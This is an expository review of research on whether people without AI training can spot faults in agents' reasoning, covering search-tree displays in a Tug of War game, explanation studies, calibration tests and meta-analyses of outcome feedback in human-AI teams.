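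Software testers call a rule that relates two runs of a program a metamorphic relation, and other researchers have used such relations to test agents that have no readable tree. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022) describes how to distinguish bad choices from unavoidable failures by comparing an agent's performance in one situation with its performance in an easier one. If a driver gets safely through a crowded road but crashes on the same road with fewer obstacles, the crash was probably avoidable. The first such tests, on three Atari-like games, used relations written by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* describes how to generate them automatically for classical planning problems. These tests can reveal that the agent has a bug in a given state, but they don't identify the false prediction behind it.

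The same idea applies to language-model agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) checks whether an agent reaches the same final state when a task is worded differently. For example, two differently worded requests to book the same meeting should leave the calendar in the same state, whatever steps the agent takes.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets everyday users supply the rules without writing code. In its example, a family counsellor asks for a plan to escort relatives to a therapy room one at a time without ever leaving certain pairs alone together. A language model translates each rule into formal logic and then back into ordinary language so the counsellor can confirm it. A separate program tests the plan against the confirmed rules and reports any violations. Twelve people who tried the system rated its plans and usability more highly with these features, but their ratings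 don't show whether they would have caught more errors.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for relying on non-specialists to find faults in this way has four premises:

1. The observer can read the individual steps of the agent's reasoning.
2. The observer knows a rule that those steps must obey.
3. When a step breaks the rule, the display makes the breach visible.
4. A broken rule is a sign of a fault that matters.

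If all four hold, someone who understands the domain can find important faults without understanding AI.

Some agents, such as MuZero, don't have steps a non-specialist can read, because they search over lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. One possible solution is to translate the numbers into something readable. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) examines a model that learned to predict video of a swinging pendulum. The model's internal state contained a quantity resembling energy, which its predictions failed to conserve. This error is similar to the example of a base that heals. But six untrained models, with random numbers inside them, also contained functions of their internal state that correlated with energy, by up to 0.908. A convincing translation can therefore be an accident, and a user who saw an impossible state on the screen couldn't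 tell whether the agent or the translation was at fault.

Another reply is to find a rule that needs no translation. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, trained a small network to infer the combined effect of the actions between two successive predicted states. If that effect doesn't match the actions in the plan, something is wrong with the prediction. Penalising such mismatches during the search raised success from 39 to 76 percent on a task that requires getting through a door between two rooms. But only a computer can carry out this check, so a human observer still can't see the violations in agents like these, as they could if designers had chosen states that people can read.

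Observers can be wrong about the rules, as the students were with 16 of their 126. They also make mistakes about things they know well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 315 candidate questions, which should need only common sense or ordinary perception, on four people. Their answers were right 80.3 percent of the time. On the 136 questions that the researchers kept, partly because at least three of the four people had solved them, the figure was 90.8 percent. One person's report of a violation therefore needs checking, which is easy in a game because anyone can look up the rule.

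A harder problem is that a very strong agent will make moves that only look wrong. A player who has always answered banelings with immortals may mistake that habit for a rule of the game. But even a very strong agent can't break the actual rules. It may find purchases that no human would consider, but it can't make a base heal, so a prediction that a base will heal is wrong even if the purchase is good. This argument applies only to strict rules. One student wrote that if the agent has banelings and the enemy has bought no immortal buildings, the enemy's base is sure to lose health. Lam and colleagues classed this as a rule that usually holds, and a stronger player might well know the exceptions.

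The healing base in the 2021 study was easy to see because its health bar had almost emptied. In an example from the 2022 interface, a base went from 1,991 health points to 1,994, which breaks the same rule but would hardly move the bar. In Khanna and colleagues' pilot, people rarely found the subtler natural faults, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten they used in the experiment. In one case, they gave a base 20 health points in one state and 100 in the next. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), some laws apply to a whole sequence of predictions, and violating them can ruin the plan without showing up in any step-by-step measure.

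Automatic checks partly answer this objection. Once someone has seen one healing base and stated the rule, a computer can find and highlight the three-point gains. But a person still has to notice the first one or think of the rule unprompted.

Many violations occur in branches that minimax discards, so the agent would have made the same choice without them. Most of the 26,540 impossible transitions in one game probably had no effect on the agent's choices. A developer can check whether a violation changed a particular decision by correcting the impossible number and rerunning the search.

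There is still reason to expect errors to affect the chosen action more often than chance would suggest, because a planner picks the option with the best predicted result, and an option can look best because the model has overrated it. Tian and colleagues measured this on the two-room task. The planner's success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39 percent after 30, while the model's own estimate of the plan kept improving. By the end, the planner was failing 52 percent of the problems it had solved in some earlier round. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, this loss was between 14 and 68 percent. The Tug of War agent is less exposed to this problem, since it compares only 20 purchases and assumes a hostile opponent, but it is also biased toward purchases that its model overrates. A fault that doesn't change one decision can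 also affect a later one, because the same network makes the predictions for every decision.

### Wrong reasoning that breaks no rule

If all four premises hold, a violation shows that something is wrong, but the absence of violations doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned agents, similarly states that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

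The failed plans that Tian and colleagues studied came with realistic predicted futures, so a person watching them would have seen nothing to object to. On the two-room task, all but one of the failed plans ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real image is. No score based on the predictions alone could reliably separate the plans that would fail from those that would work.

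*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in models that predict what a robot's actions will do. Trained annotators checked the predicted videos for physical impossibilities, such as objects that changed shape or vanished. They also looked at what the models predicted when the robot's action should fail, for example because its grip was too weak. One model's videos were physically plausible 97 percent of the time, yet it predicted success in more than a third of the cases where the action should have failed.

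Adding more rules helps, but rules that only compare predictions with one another can miss a model whose predictions are consistent but wrong. *IMPLY* (2026) considers a model that predicts how far an object will slide when pushed at different speeds. Each prediction implies something about the object's weight and friction, so a checker can test whether the predictions all describe the same object. A model that ignores the actual object passes this test as easily as an accurate one, because its predictions agree with each other. Observing two real pushes was enough to detect the problem.

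## Whether people without AI training find an agent's faults

Anyone who knows the rules of Tug of War can see that a prediction of a healing base is wrong once somebody points to it, but finding it unprompted on a screen full of others is much harder. The experiment Khanna and colleagues published in February 2022 is the most direct test of whether people without AI training can find such faults unprompted. Its participants found a few of the faults but missed most.

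### Ten faults in two decisions

Sixty-five people took part in online sessions of about two hours. Their median age was 24, and 44 of them were students. Coin flips assigned 33 people to a group that worked through After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) and 32 to a comparison group. A researcher spent 30 to 40 minutes teaching them the game and the display. Everyone then watched the same Tug of War game, which paused at decisions 8 and 15. At each pause, they predicted what the agent would buy, watched what it bought, and opened the search tree to look for problems. They had 10 to 40 minutes for each decision.

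The tree showed five of the 20 purchases the agent had evaluated: the two best, the middle one and the two worst. Each decision contained five faults, all in the visible part of the tree. The researchers had found them by running scripts over the agent's predictions and checking the results by hand. Half the faults were false predictions of the next state, such as 21 marines in a lane where the agent owned four marine buildings. The rest were false estimates of how the game would end. In one, the agent predicted a win although its base had no health left in the predicted state.

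The researchers exaggerated all but one of these faults. In the exception, both players made the same top-lane purchases in three branches of the tree, but one branch predicted one fewer marine in that lane.

### The seven steps of the review

The US Army devised after-action reviews in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted the method so that one person could review an AI agent with a facilitator's help. They tried it on 11 students, who reviewed every third decision of a Tug of War game.

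| Step | What happened in the 2020 study |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explained the game and how the review would work |
| 2. Explain the agent's objective | The facilitator explained what the agent was trying to achieve |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | The student said what should happen in the next three rounds |
| 4. Identify what happened | The student watched the rounds and described them |
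| 5. Examine why it happened | The student suggested reasons, then studied the search tree while thinking aloud |
| 6. Formalize learning from the decision | The student said what they would change, and whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them |
| 7. Formalize learning overall | The student filled in a questionnaire about the whole session |

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for every decision under review. The questions seem to prompt different kinds of thinking. Dodge and colleagues sorted the answers from these early studies and found that asking what should happen mostly produced remarks about possible outcomes, while asking what to change mostly produced remarks about how to get a different decision.

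Everyone in the 2022 experiment, including the comparison group, had the tutorial, predicted the agent's purchase and described what it had done, which roughly covers the first four steps. Only the AAR/AI group had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, first for the decision and then for every problem they reported. That group could also label each problem, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The comparison group marked and described problems in any order. The experiment therefore tests these additions more than the seven steps as a whole.

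### What the two groups found

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten faults | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Recall, false next states | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, false estimates of the ending | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The difference in precision is of medium size and only just significant (p = 0.046). The AAR/AI group had higher recall for both types of fault, but the split by type is approximate because the labels of two faults seem to be swapped in the published list. For example, an immortal that no building could have produced is listed as a false estimate of the ending.

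These averages include partial credit. Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place in the tree and up to one for describing what was wrong there. A recall of 0.233 is therefore 4.7 points out of 20, the same as locating and fully describing 2.3 faults. The comparison group averaged 1.6 points, less than full credit for one fault.

The precision figures probably make the participants look more careless than they were. A second report of the same fault earned no points but still counted as a report. The AAR/AI group also used labels such as "no problem" 70 times, often to record that a place they had marked was fine after all, and the scoring formula apparently counts those as reports too. More importantly, the researchers told everyone, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem", but scored them against a list of ten faults. Someone who reported a purchase as bad strategy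 was following the instructions but earned no points. Still, a developer who received one person's 13 reports would have to read all of them to find two or three of the faults on the list.

### "Almost six times as likely"

Khanna and colleagues also write that people using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. This claim is easy to misread because it is based on an odds ratio (5.889), not a ratio of probabilities. If 50 of 100 people in one group find a fault, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. If 20 of 100 people in another group find it, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is then 4, although only 2.5 times as many people in the first group found the fault.

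Mean recall was 2.9 times as high with AAR/AI (0.233 versus 0.080). Treating those figures as probabilities and converting them to odds gives a ratio of 3.5, so using odds explains only a small part of the gap between 2.9 and 5.889. Most of the rest probably comes from calculating a ratio for each fault and then averaging the ratios. A ratio becomes very large when hardly anyone in the comparison group found the fault, as these invented figures show.

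| Fault | Found with AAR/AI | Found without | Ratio of shares | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 33 | 6 of 32 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| B | 8 of 33 | 1 of 32 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| Both combined | 20 of 66 | 7 of 64 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The first group found 2.8 times as many faults as the comparison group. "About three times as many" is a fairer summary of the experiment than the average of the two odds ratios, which is 6.2. A single person's result can also change that average a lot. If one more person in the comparison group had found fault B, the odds ratio for that fault would have dropped from 9.9 to 4.8.

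### How far the result reaches

Both groups saw the same search tree, so the difference between them is evidence about the review procedure. No group watched the replay without the tree, so the experiment did not measure how much the tree itself helped. The comparison group is the closest to a test of the display alone, and its members earned 8 percent of the available points.

It isn't clear why the procedure helped. People in the AAR/AI group spent significantly longer on both decisions, although the comparison group was free to take more time. The procedure may have helped only because having to finish each row kept people looking longer. If so, a much simpler rule, such as a minimum time per row, might work nearly as well.

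The labels may have helped too. People who used labels about the agent's reasoning, such as "bad prediction" (r = 0.54), about counting (0.50) or about the game (0.46) tended to score higher. One participant used the label "number" to report that the agent should have had nine marines but the display showed six. These correlations don't show that labelling improves the search, because people who understood the tree well would probably have written better labels anyway. The groups didn't differ significantly in reported workload, though 14 of the 65 people skipped that questionnaire.

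The search was also easier than a real one in several ways. The researchers chose two decisions that they knew contained faults and cut the tree down to a part that included all ten faults. They told participants in advance that the agent would lose, and the tutorial gave a violation of the game's rules as an example of a problem. Pat, the test pilot, would have to work out which of many decisions to examine, without knowing whether there was anything to find. But the participants had first seen the game and the display less than an hour before they began searching, and Khanna and colleagues think two hours was too short for the task. People who used such a tool every week might do better.

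Nobody in the comparison group found the fault that the researchers left at its natural size, and only a few people using AAR/AI did. One small fault is too little evidence to estimate how well the procedure works on naturally occurring faults.

### Reward bars, saliency maps and no explanation

An earlier experiment by the same research group did include people who saw no explanation. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) report it in full in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the study with 124 people in September and October 2018. None of the participants was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course, and 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

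The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each of 14 decisions it attacked something in one quadrant, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging friends. It didn't search ahead. One explanation, the reward bars, split the agent's estimate of future points by type, such as points for destroying enemy forts. The other, a saliency map, highlighted the objects that most affected the estimate. The researchers produced it by altering one object at a time, such as turning an enemy into a friend, and measuring how much the estimate changed. About 30 people saw the bars, 30 the saliency maps, 30 both and 30 neither.

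At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Full marks required four ideas: that it behaves consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Participants earned a little extra for finer observations and lost a few points for misconceptions. The published variances imply that people who saw both explanations outscored people who saw neither by about 23 points, where 100 is full marks (p = 0.005), an effect size of about 0.7. When the groups were combined, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

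During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side. Its estimates still included that risk after the random actions had stopped, so it predicted heavy losses from damage to friends, although it never seemed to attack them if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and treat it as a kind of bug. Only eight of the 62 people who had seen reward bars (13 percent) described it, but none of the other 62 did. This is better evidence than the AAR/AI experiment that an explanation can itself reveal faulty reasoning to non-specialists, particularly since the agent's behaviour gave so little sign of the fault. The count comes from general descriptions of the agent, so other people may have noticed the problem without mentioning it.

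People who saw the bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (g = 0.54). Those who saw both also felt more time pressure than the researchers expected from adding the separate effects of the two explanations (d = 0.59).

### Did two explanations make predictions worse?

Before each decision, participants also predicted which quadrant the agent would attack. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. At decision 6, one person with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another person, who had both explanations, tried to account for the tank's own health, whether each object was a friend or an enemy, and the targets' health, and chose the wrong quadrant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the extra information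 overwhelmed people.

That may be true, but with four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance. The group with both explanations also had more to read than the two separate explanations combined, because it saw four rows of saliency maps while the saliency group saw one.

The reward bars seemed to help with some decisions. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map, which surprised most participants. At one of the three decisions that involved enemy tanks, 77 percent of participants predicted wrongly. The two groups with reward bars were the most accurate at all three, perhaps because the bars showed that the agent expected more points from attacking forts.

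Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, reanalysed these predictions with a score that gives partial credit, so people lose less for predicting the agent's second choice than for predicting its last. They found no significant difference between the four groups, whether they scored by the agent's ranking of the options (p = 0.59) or by the values it assigned to them (p = 0.87). There is therefore no good statistical evidence that seeing both explanations made people's predictions worse overall, or that any of the explanations made them better.

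They also ran a new experiment with 86 people and a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. Participants saw none, some or all of three charts of the agent's scores for the squares, and predicted four of its moves. In order, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people predicted the moves exactly. A question that almost everybody gets right, or almost everybody gets wrong, can't show which explanation is better, but partial credit recovers some of the lost information. On the second move, for example, only three people were right, but 62 percent chose one of the agent's four highest-ranked squares.

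With this scoring, people who saw one particular pair of charts did significantly worse on the first move (p = 0.042). On average they chose a square about 15 places below the agent's choice, compared with about 11 for people with no explanation. This was one significant result among several tests, so chance could easily have produced it.

### Telling a flawed agent from a normal one

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) gave a different task to 60 people who were not machine-learning experts. The researchers trained two agents to play the video game Space Invaders and hid from one the part of the screen that showed its own ship. That agent learned to score almost as well as the normal one, and its flaw was hard to notice from watching it play.

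Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one they thought was faulty. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent. Each explanation showed a moment from the game next to a similar image in which the agent would have acted differently, with the differences highlighted. For each explanation, participants ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw the totals of their answers for each agent and again said which one they thought was faulty.

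Half the participants saw images from a neural network trained to change the original as little as possible. The other half saw the most similar real moment the researchers' program could find among 25 million recorded frames.

| | Correct before explanations | Correct after explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Nearest real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

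The generated images worked because they never moved the flawed agent's ship, even when they changed other things. Nobody in that group had identified the hidden object from the videos, but 60 percent did after seeing the images. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways, with aliens appearing or disappearing, and sometimes the ship had also moved, which hid the flaw. The fall from 19 to 14 correct answers could be chance (p = 0.14). Olson and colleagues write that both kinds of image significantly helped people identify the flawed agent, but their own figures for the real frames contradict this.

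Comparing people's answers before and after the explanations is weak evidence on its own, because they had more time to think before answering again. The comparison between 27 and 14 correct answers is stronger, because both groups went through the same steps. However, the researchers used a different setting for the flawed agent's image generator to make its changes easier to see. Participants also knew that one of the two agents was faulty, and they chose the hidden object from a list of four. Pat wouldn't know that there was a fault or what the possibilities were.

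This method is also unusually well suited to revealing a missing input. An image that shows which objects affect a choice can reveal that the agent ignores its ship, but it contains no predicted outcome, so it would not help in finding a healing base.

### What counts as understanding an agent

All 60 people in Olson and colleagues' experiment said they found the explanations useful, including the 30 who saw real frames, yet fewer than half of those 30 could identify the flawed agent afterwards. Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them is a reasonable way to learn whether they would want to use it, but not whether they understood the agent.

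Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue generally against relying on such ratings, because the answers can depend on who the participants are and how the researchers word the questions. They prefer to judge an explanation by whether it changes what people do, and they compare several ways of measuring this.

Asking people to predict an agent's next action is a test that is easy to score and works for almost any agent. But people can guess right without understanding the agent, and a single action reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds of them to reach its goal. The test is also a poor measure of whether people find faults. Someone could learn that the agent usually buys marines without noticing that it wrongly predicts that bases will heal, or notice that fault and still not know what the agent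 will buy next. Asking people to pick the agent's goal from a list avoids some of these problems, but researchers then have to train several agents with different goals.

Choosing between agents, or ranking several, is closer to a decision someone might have to make before using one, but it can hide a lack of understanding. Of the 27 people who picked the flawed Space Invaders agent after seeing the generated images, at least nine couldn't say what was wrong with it. They might not have known when it was safe to rely on the agent or what a developer should repair.

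Locating a fault is the most demanding of these tests and best fits the claim that non-specialists can spot reasoning that breaks common sense. A person has to point to a particular step and say why it is wrong, which is hard to do by luck. But researchers need to know the faults beforehand. Khanna and colleagues found theirs with scripts that looked for broken rules, so the experiment gives little evidence about faults that can't be detected with rules.

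Even a person who locates a fault correctly may not know when to override the agent, which is what Pat has to decide. Mai and colleagues asked their students whether they would let the agent make each kind of decision for them, but had no answer key for scoring the replies. Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well a person and an agent complete a task together. For example, researchers could let people override the agent and count how many games they won. Gyevnar and Towers add that a team can do well without any explanation, so the experiment would also need a group that saw none.

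## Comparing predicted outcomes with actual outcomes

A prediction can be consistent with all the rules of the game and still be wrong. If the Tug of War agent predicts that an enemy base will lose a third of its health in the next wave, a player has no reason to object, since that could easily happen. Comparing the prediction with the base's actual health thirty seconds later can reveal an error that nobody could have found by studying the search tree.

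Some participants in the studies by Dodge and colleagues used results in this way. The researchers designed their questions to make people reflect on their own expectations, but one person also checked the agent's predictions, writing "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." People who saw only a score for each action had no predicted states to check, and their four criticisms of the agent all concerned strategy. Three were about money it left unspent at decision 36. The agent won the game at decision 37, so leaving the money unspent evidently did no harm.

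### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

| Comparison | What a mismatch suggests | Example with Pat, the test pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The system's prediction with the result | The system's model of its surroundings is wrong, or chance intervened | The aircraft predicts a landing on the centre line and comes down well to the left |
| The user's prediction with the system's action | The user's mental model is wrong | Pat expects the aircraft to abandon the landing, but it lands |
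| The user's judgement with the correct answer | The user relied on the system when they shouldn't have, or the reverse | Pat leaves the aircraft in control when taking over would have been safer |

Doing well on one comparison doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Pat might be able to predict everything the aircraft will do and still not know which of those actions are mistakes. An aircraft that makes excellent predictions might still surprise Pat constantly.

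The wording of a question can blur the difference between a forecast and advice. The after-action review in these studies asks, "What do you think should happen in the next round(s)?", which invites either, and the students made both kinds of remark. One said the agent would "probably buy another baneling", and another said "we have to use minerals to buy immortal here." If the agent then does something else, a student who made a forecast learns that their mental model was off, but one who gave advice learns only that they disagree with the agent. It would be better to ask separately what the agent will do and what the person would do.

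People can also credit an agent with predictions it never made. One student felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, although the agent looked only two waves ahead and the display showed no plan beyond that. If the agent had never attacked the base, the failed prediction would have been the student's, not the agent's.

Another participant found it interesting that the agent "keeps assuming an attack on the bottom". Minimax picks the opponent's reply that would be worst for the agent, even if another is more likely, so a different purchase by the opponent isn't in itself an error. A fairer test is to find the branch of the search tree with the purchases both players actually made and compare its predicted state with the actual one. Sometimes that branch doesn't exist, because the agent considers only ten of the opponent's possible purchases.

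### How many losses are too many

If an agent gives itself a 90 percent chance of winning and then loses, that one loss is little evidence about the agent, because even an agent with accurate estimates loses one in ten of such games. A better test uses many games in which the agent made the same estimate. If it wins about 90 percent of them, its estimates are well calibrated at that level.

In 20 such games, an accurate agent would lose two on average. The probability of *k* losses is the number of ways to choose *k* games out of 20, multiplied by 0.1 to the power *k* and by 0.9 to the power 20 − *k*. For eight losses this is 125,970 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9¹², or about 0.00036. Adding the probabilities of nine to 20 losses gives a probability of about 0.0004 for eight or more losses.

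| Losses in 20 games | Chance of at least this many if 90 percent is accurate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61 percent |
| 4 | 13 percent |
| 5 | 4 percent |
| 6 | 1 percent |
| 8 | 0.04 percent, or 4 in 10,000 |

Eight losses would therefore be strong evidence that the agent is overconfident, while four would be weak evidence. A real problem can also go undetected in a small sample. If the agent's true chance of winning is 80 percent, it will lose five or more of the 20 games only 37 percent of the time, so a developer who waits for five losses before investigating will probably miss the overconfidence.

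The calculation assumes that the games are independent and were not chosen for their outcomes. Twenty estimates from one game don't count as 20 tests, because they share one result. The 13 games that Lam and colleagues searched for flaws would not be suitable either, because they were chosen as losses, which makes the agent's win rate in them 0 percent.

Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration in the conditions that matter. If Pat's aircraft had reported 97 percent confidence in every decision, its confidence would have matched its overall record, but in heavy crosswinds it was right only 40 percent of the time. Developers can find this problem by checking each condition separately, but doing so creates false alarms. If a developer checks 50 conditions with 20 games each, and a predicted 90 percent chance of winning is accurate in all of them, about two will still show five or more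 losses by chance.

Wins and losses are also a slow way to learn, because each game has only one result, whereas predicted states can be compared with actual states after every wave. But the fighting is partly random, so a single comparison is weak evidence. If the same battle can leave anywhere from three to nine marines alive, a prediction of six followed by a result of four says little about the model's accuracy. A prediction that is too high by two marines on average, over hundreds of battles, points to a fault in the model.

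### What results can't show

At the first level of its search, the agent predicts the results of 200 pairs of purchases, but the players make at most one of those pairs, so the other predictions can't be compared with actual results. This is especially a problem when the agent underrates a good purchase, because it won't make that purchase and nobody will see how well it would have worked. Similarly, if Pat takes over in every strong crosswind, the landings may be safer, but nobody will learn whether the aircraft has improved. An accurate simulator can supply some of the missing results.

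Results can also come too late to be useful, or not at all. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, give financial, dietary and career advice as examples where the outcome may take a long time to appear. A rejected job application has many possible causes besides the assistant's advice, and some political or personal questions never get a definite answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately gave participants no feedback on whether their decisions were correct, because professionals often work without it.

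Even a prompt and clear result can mislead people because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. An agent that chooses a purchase with a 90 percent chance of working out over one with a 60 percent chance has made the right choice, even if the purchase turns out badly. If the agent picks the 60 percent option and it turns out well, a reviewer may never look at the mistake.

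The after-action review in the Oregon State experiments may encourage this bias, because people watch the result before they open the search tree. Khanna and colleagues' participants also knew beforehand that the agent would lose, which may have made sound purchases look suspicious. Asking people to rate each decision before they see its result would reduce the problem. They could then look at the result and decide which predictions to examine again.

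### Feedback and explanations across many studies

Outcome feedback means telling people the correct answer or the actual result after they decide. It could make explanations more useful by helping people learn which ones tend to accompany mistakes. The best starting point for an overview is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

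Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show why it matters to measure the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help. The AI improved their accuracy, but it was right 73 percent of the time on its own. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. They were right 81 percent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, and together they reached 90 percent.

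The result for hotel reviews is closer to the average. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

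In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. Most participants had very little. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback. The table shows how people and AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone.

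| Conditions | Effect sizes | g | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without feedback, explanations were associated with clearly worse joint performance. With feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero. The two estimates differ by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanation, feedback seemed to make no difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

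This is a plausible reading, but none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations. Their tasks were predicting whether offenders would reoffend; classifying product reviews and answering law-school admission questions; labelling images; and classifying photographs of things such as leaves. These tasks, rather than the feedback, could have produced the better results.

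The relative ability of people and AI is an obvious possible confounder. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat the better of the two when people were the stronger partner (g = 0.46) and fell short when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). That gap is larger than the gap between explanations with and without feedback. If people were stronger in the feedback studies, feedback would look helpful even if it did nothing. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, adding a different study characteristic each time, and the direction of the effects never changed. This is reassuring, but with four studies these checks can't rule out much.

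The averages may also hide some learning. A person who relied on the AI badly for the first 15 cases and well for the last 15 would have a mediocre average. Only three of the ten feedback studies tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. Berger and colleagues reanalysed three datasets that recorded every case and found that people did learn to follow a better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

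The studies in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI. By October, they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allowed that comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Outcome feedback isn't among the characteristics the paper discusses, so it doesn't test Berger and colleagues' idea.

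### Experiments that vary the feedback

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test so far. In two experiments with a total of 1,511 participants, people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no explanation, a chart of the factors that influenced the AI's predictions in general, or a chart of the factors that influenced its prediction for that couple. In half the conditions, participants also learned what the couple had decided.

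Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI's prediction)

Someone who starts at 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 80 percent and revises to 70 percent has a weight of 0.75. Revising to 90 percent gives 1.25, which counts as overshooting, and revising down to 30 percent gives −0.25, which counts as contradicting the AI.

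Feedback raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had smaller, inconsistent effects. Accuracy improved less than trust did, and feedback improved it significantly only in the first experiment. Combining explanations with feedback produced no extra benefit for trust or accuracy, which counts against Berger and colleagues' idea. But people saw only ten couples after two practice rounds, and bar charts of what influenced the AI may not help anyone recognise its mistakes.

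Feedback also made people's responses more extreme. Overshooting rose from 8 to 21 percent of responses, and contradicting from 3 to 7 percent. Ahn and colleagues argue that both harmed accuracy. That seems right for contradicting, but moderate overshooting was associated with smaller errors, which kept shrinking up to a weight of about 2. This is partly because a couple either wants a second date or doesn't, so guesses are scored against an outcome of 0 or 100 percent. If the true chance is 80 percent, a guess of 100 percent will be off by 20 points on average and a guess of 80 percent by 32.

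People who received feedback gave the AI's advice less weight right after it had misled them, and their next predictions tended to be worse. Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, but the AI was more accurate than the participants on average, and a single bad result was weak evidence against it, just as one loss is weak evidence against a forecast that gave a 90 percent chance of winning. Ahn and colleagues connect their results to a finding by Hidalgo and colleagues that people judge one another by intentions but judge machines by outcomes.

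Jones and colleagues found a much larger effect of feedback with a language model. In their third experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice from an assistant on five of them. On the first four, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answers along the way. The table shows how many of the students who discussed the questions with the assistant switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

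| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67 percent | 21 percent |
| Without feedback | 38 percent | 48 percent |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, so these students had apparently not worked out from the conversations whether it was reliable. With feedback, students quickly learned how reliable the assistant had been in general, but this made those with the good assistant more vulnerable when it was finally wrong. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell which answers are wrong, and they can't do that from a track record alone. An explanation might help them do so if it looks different when the system is mistaken.

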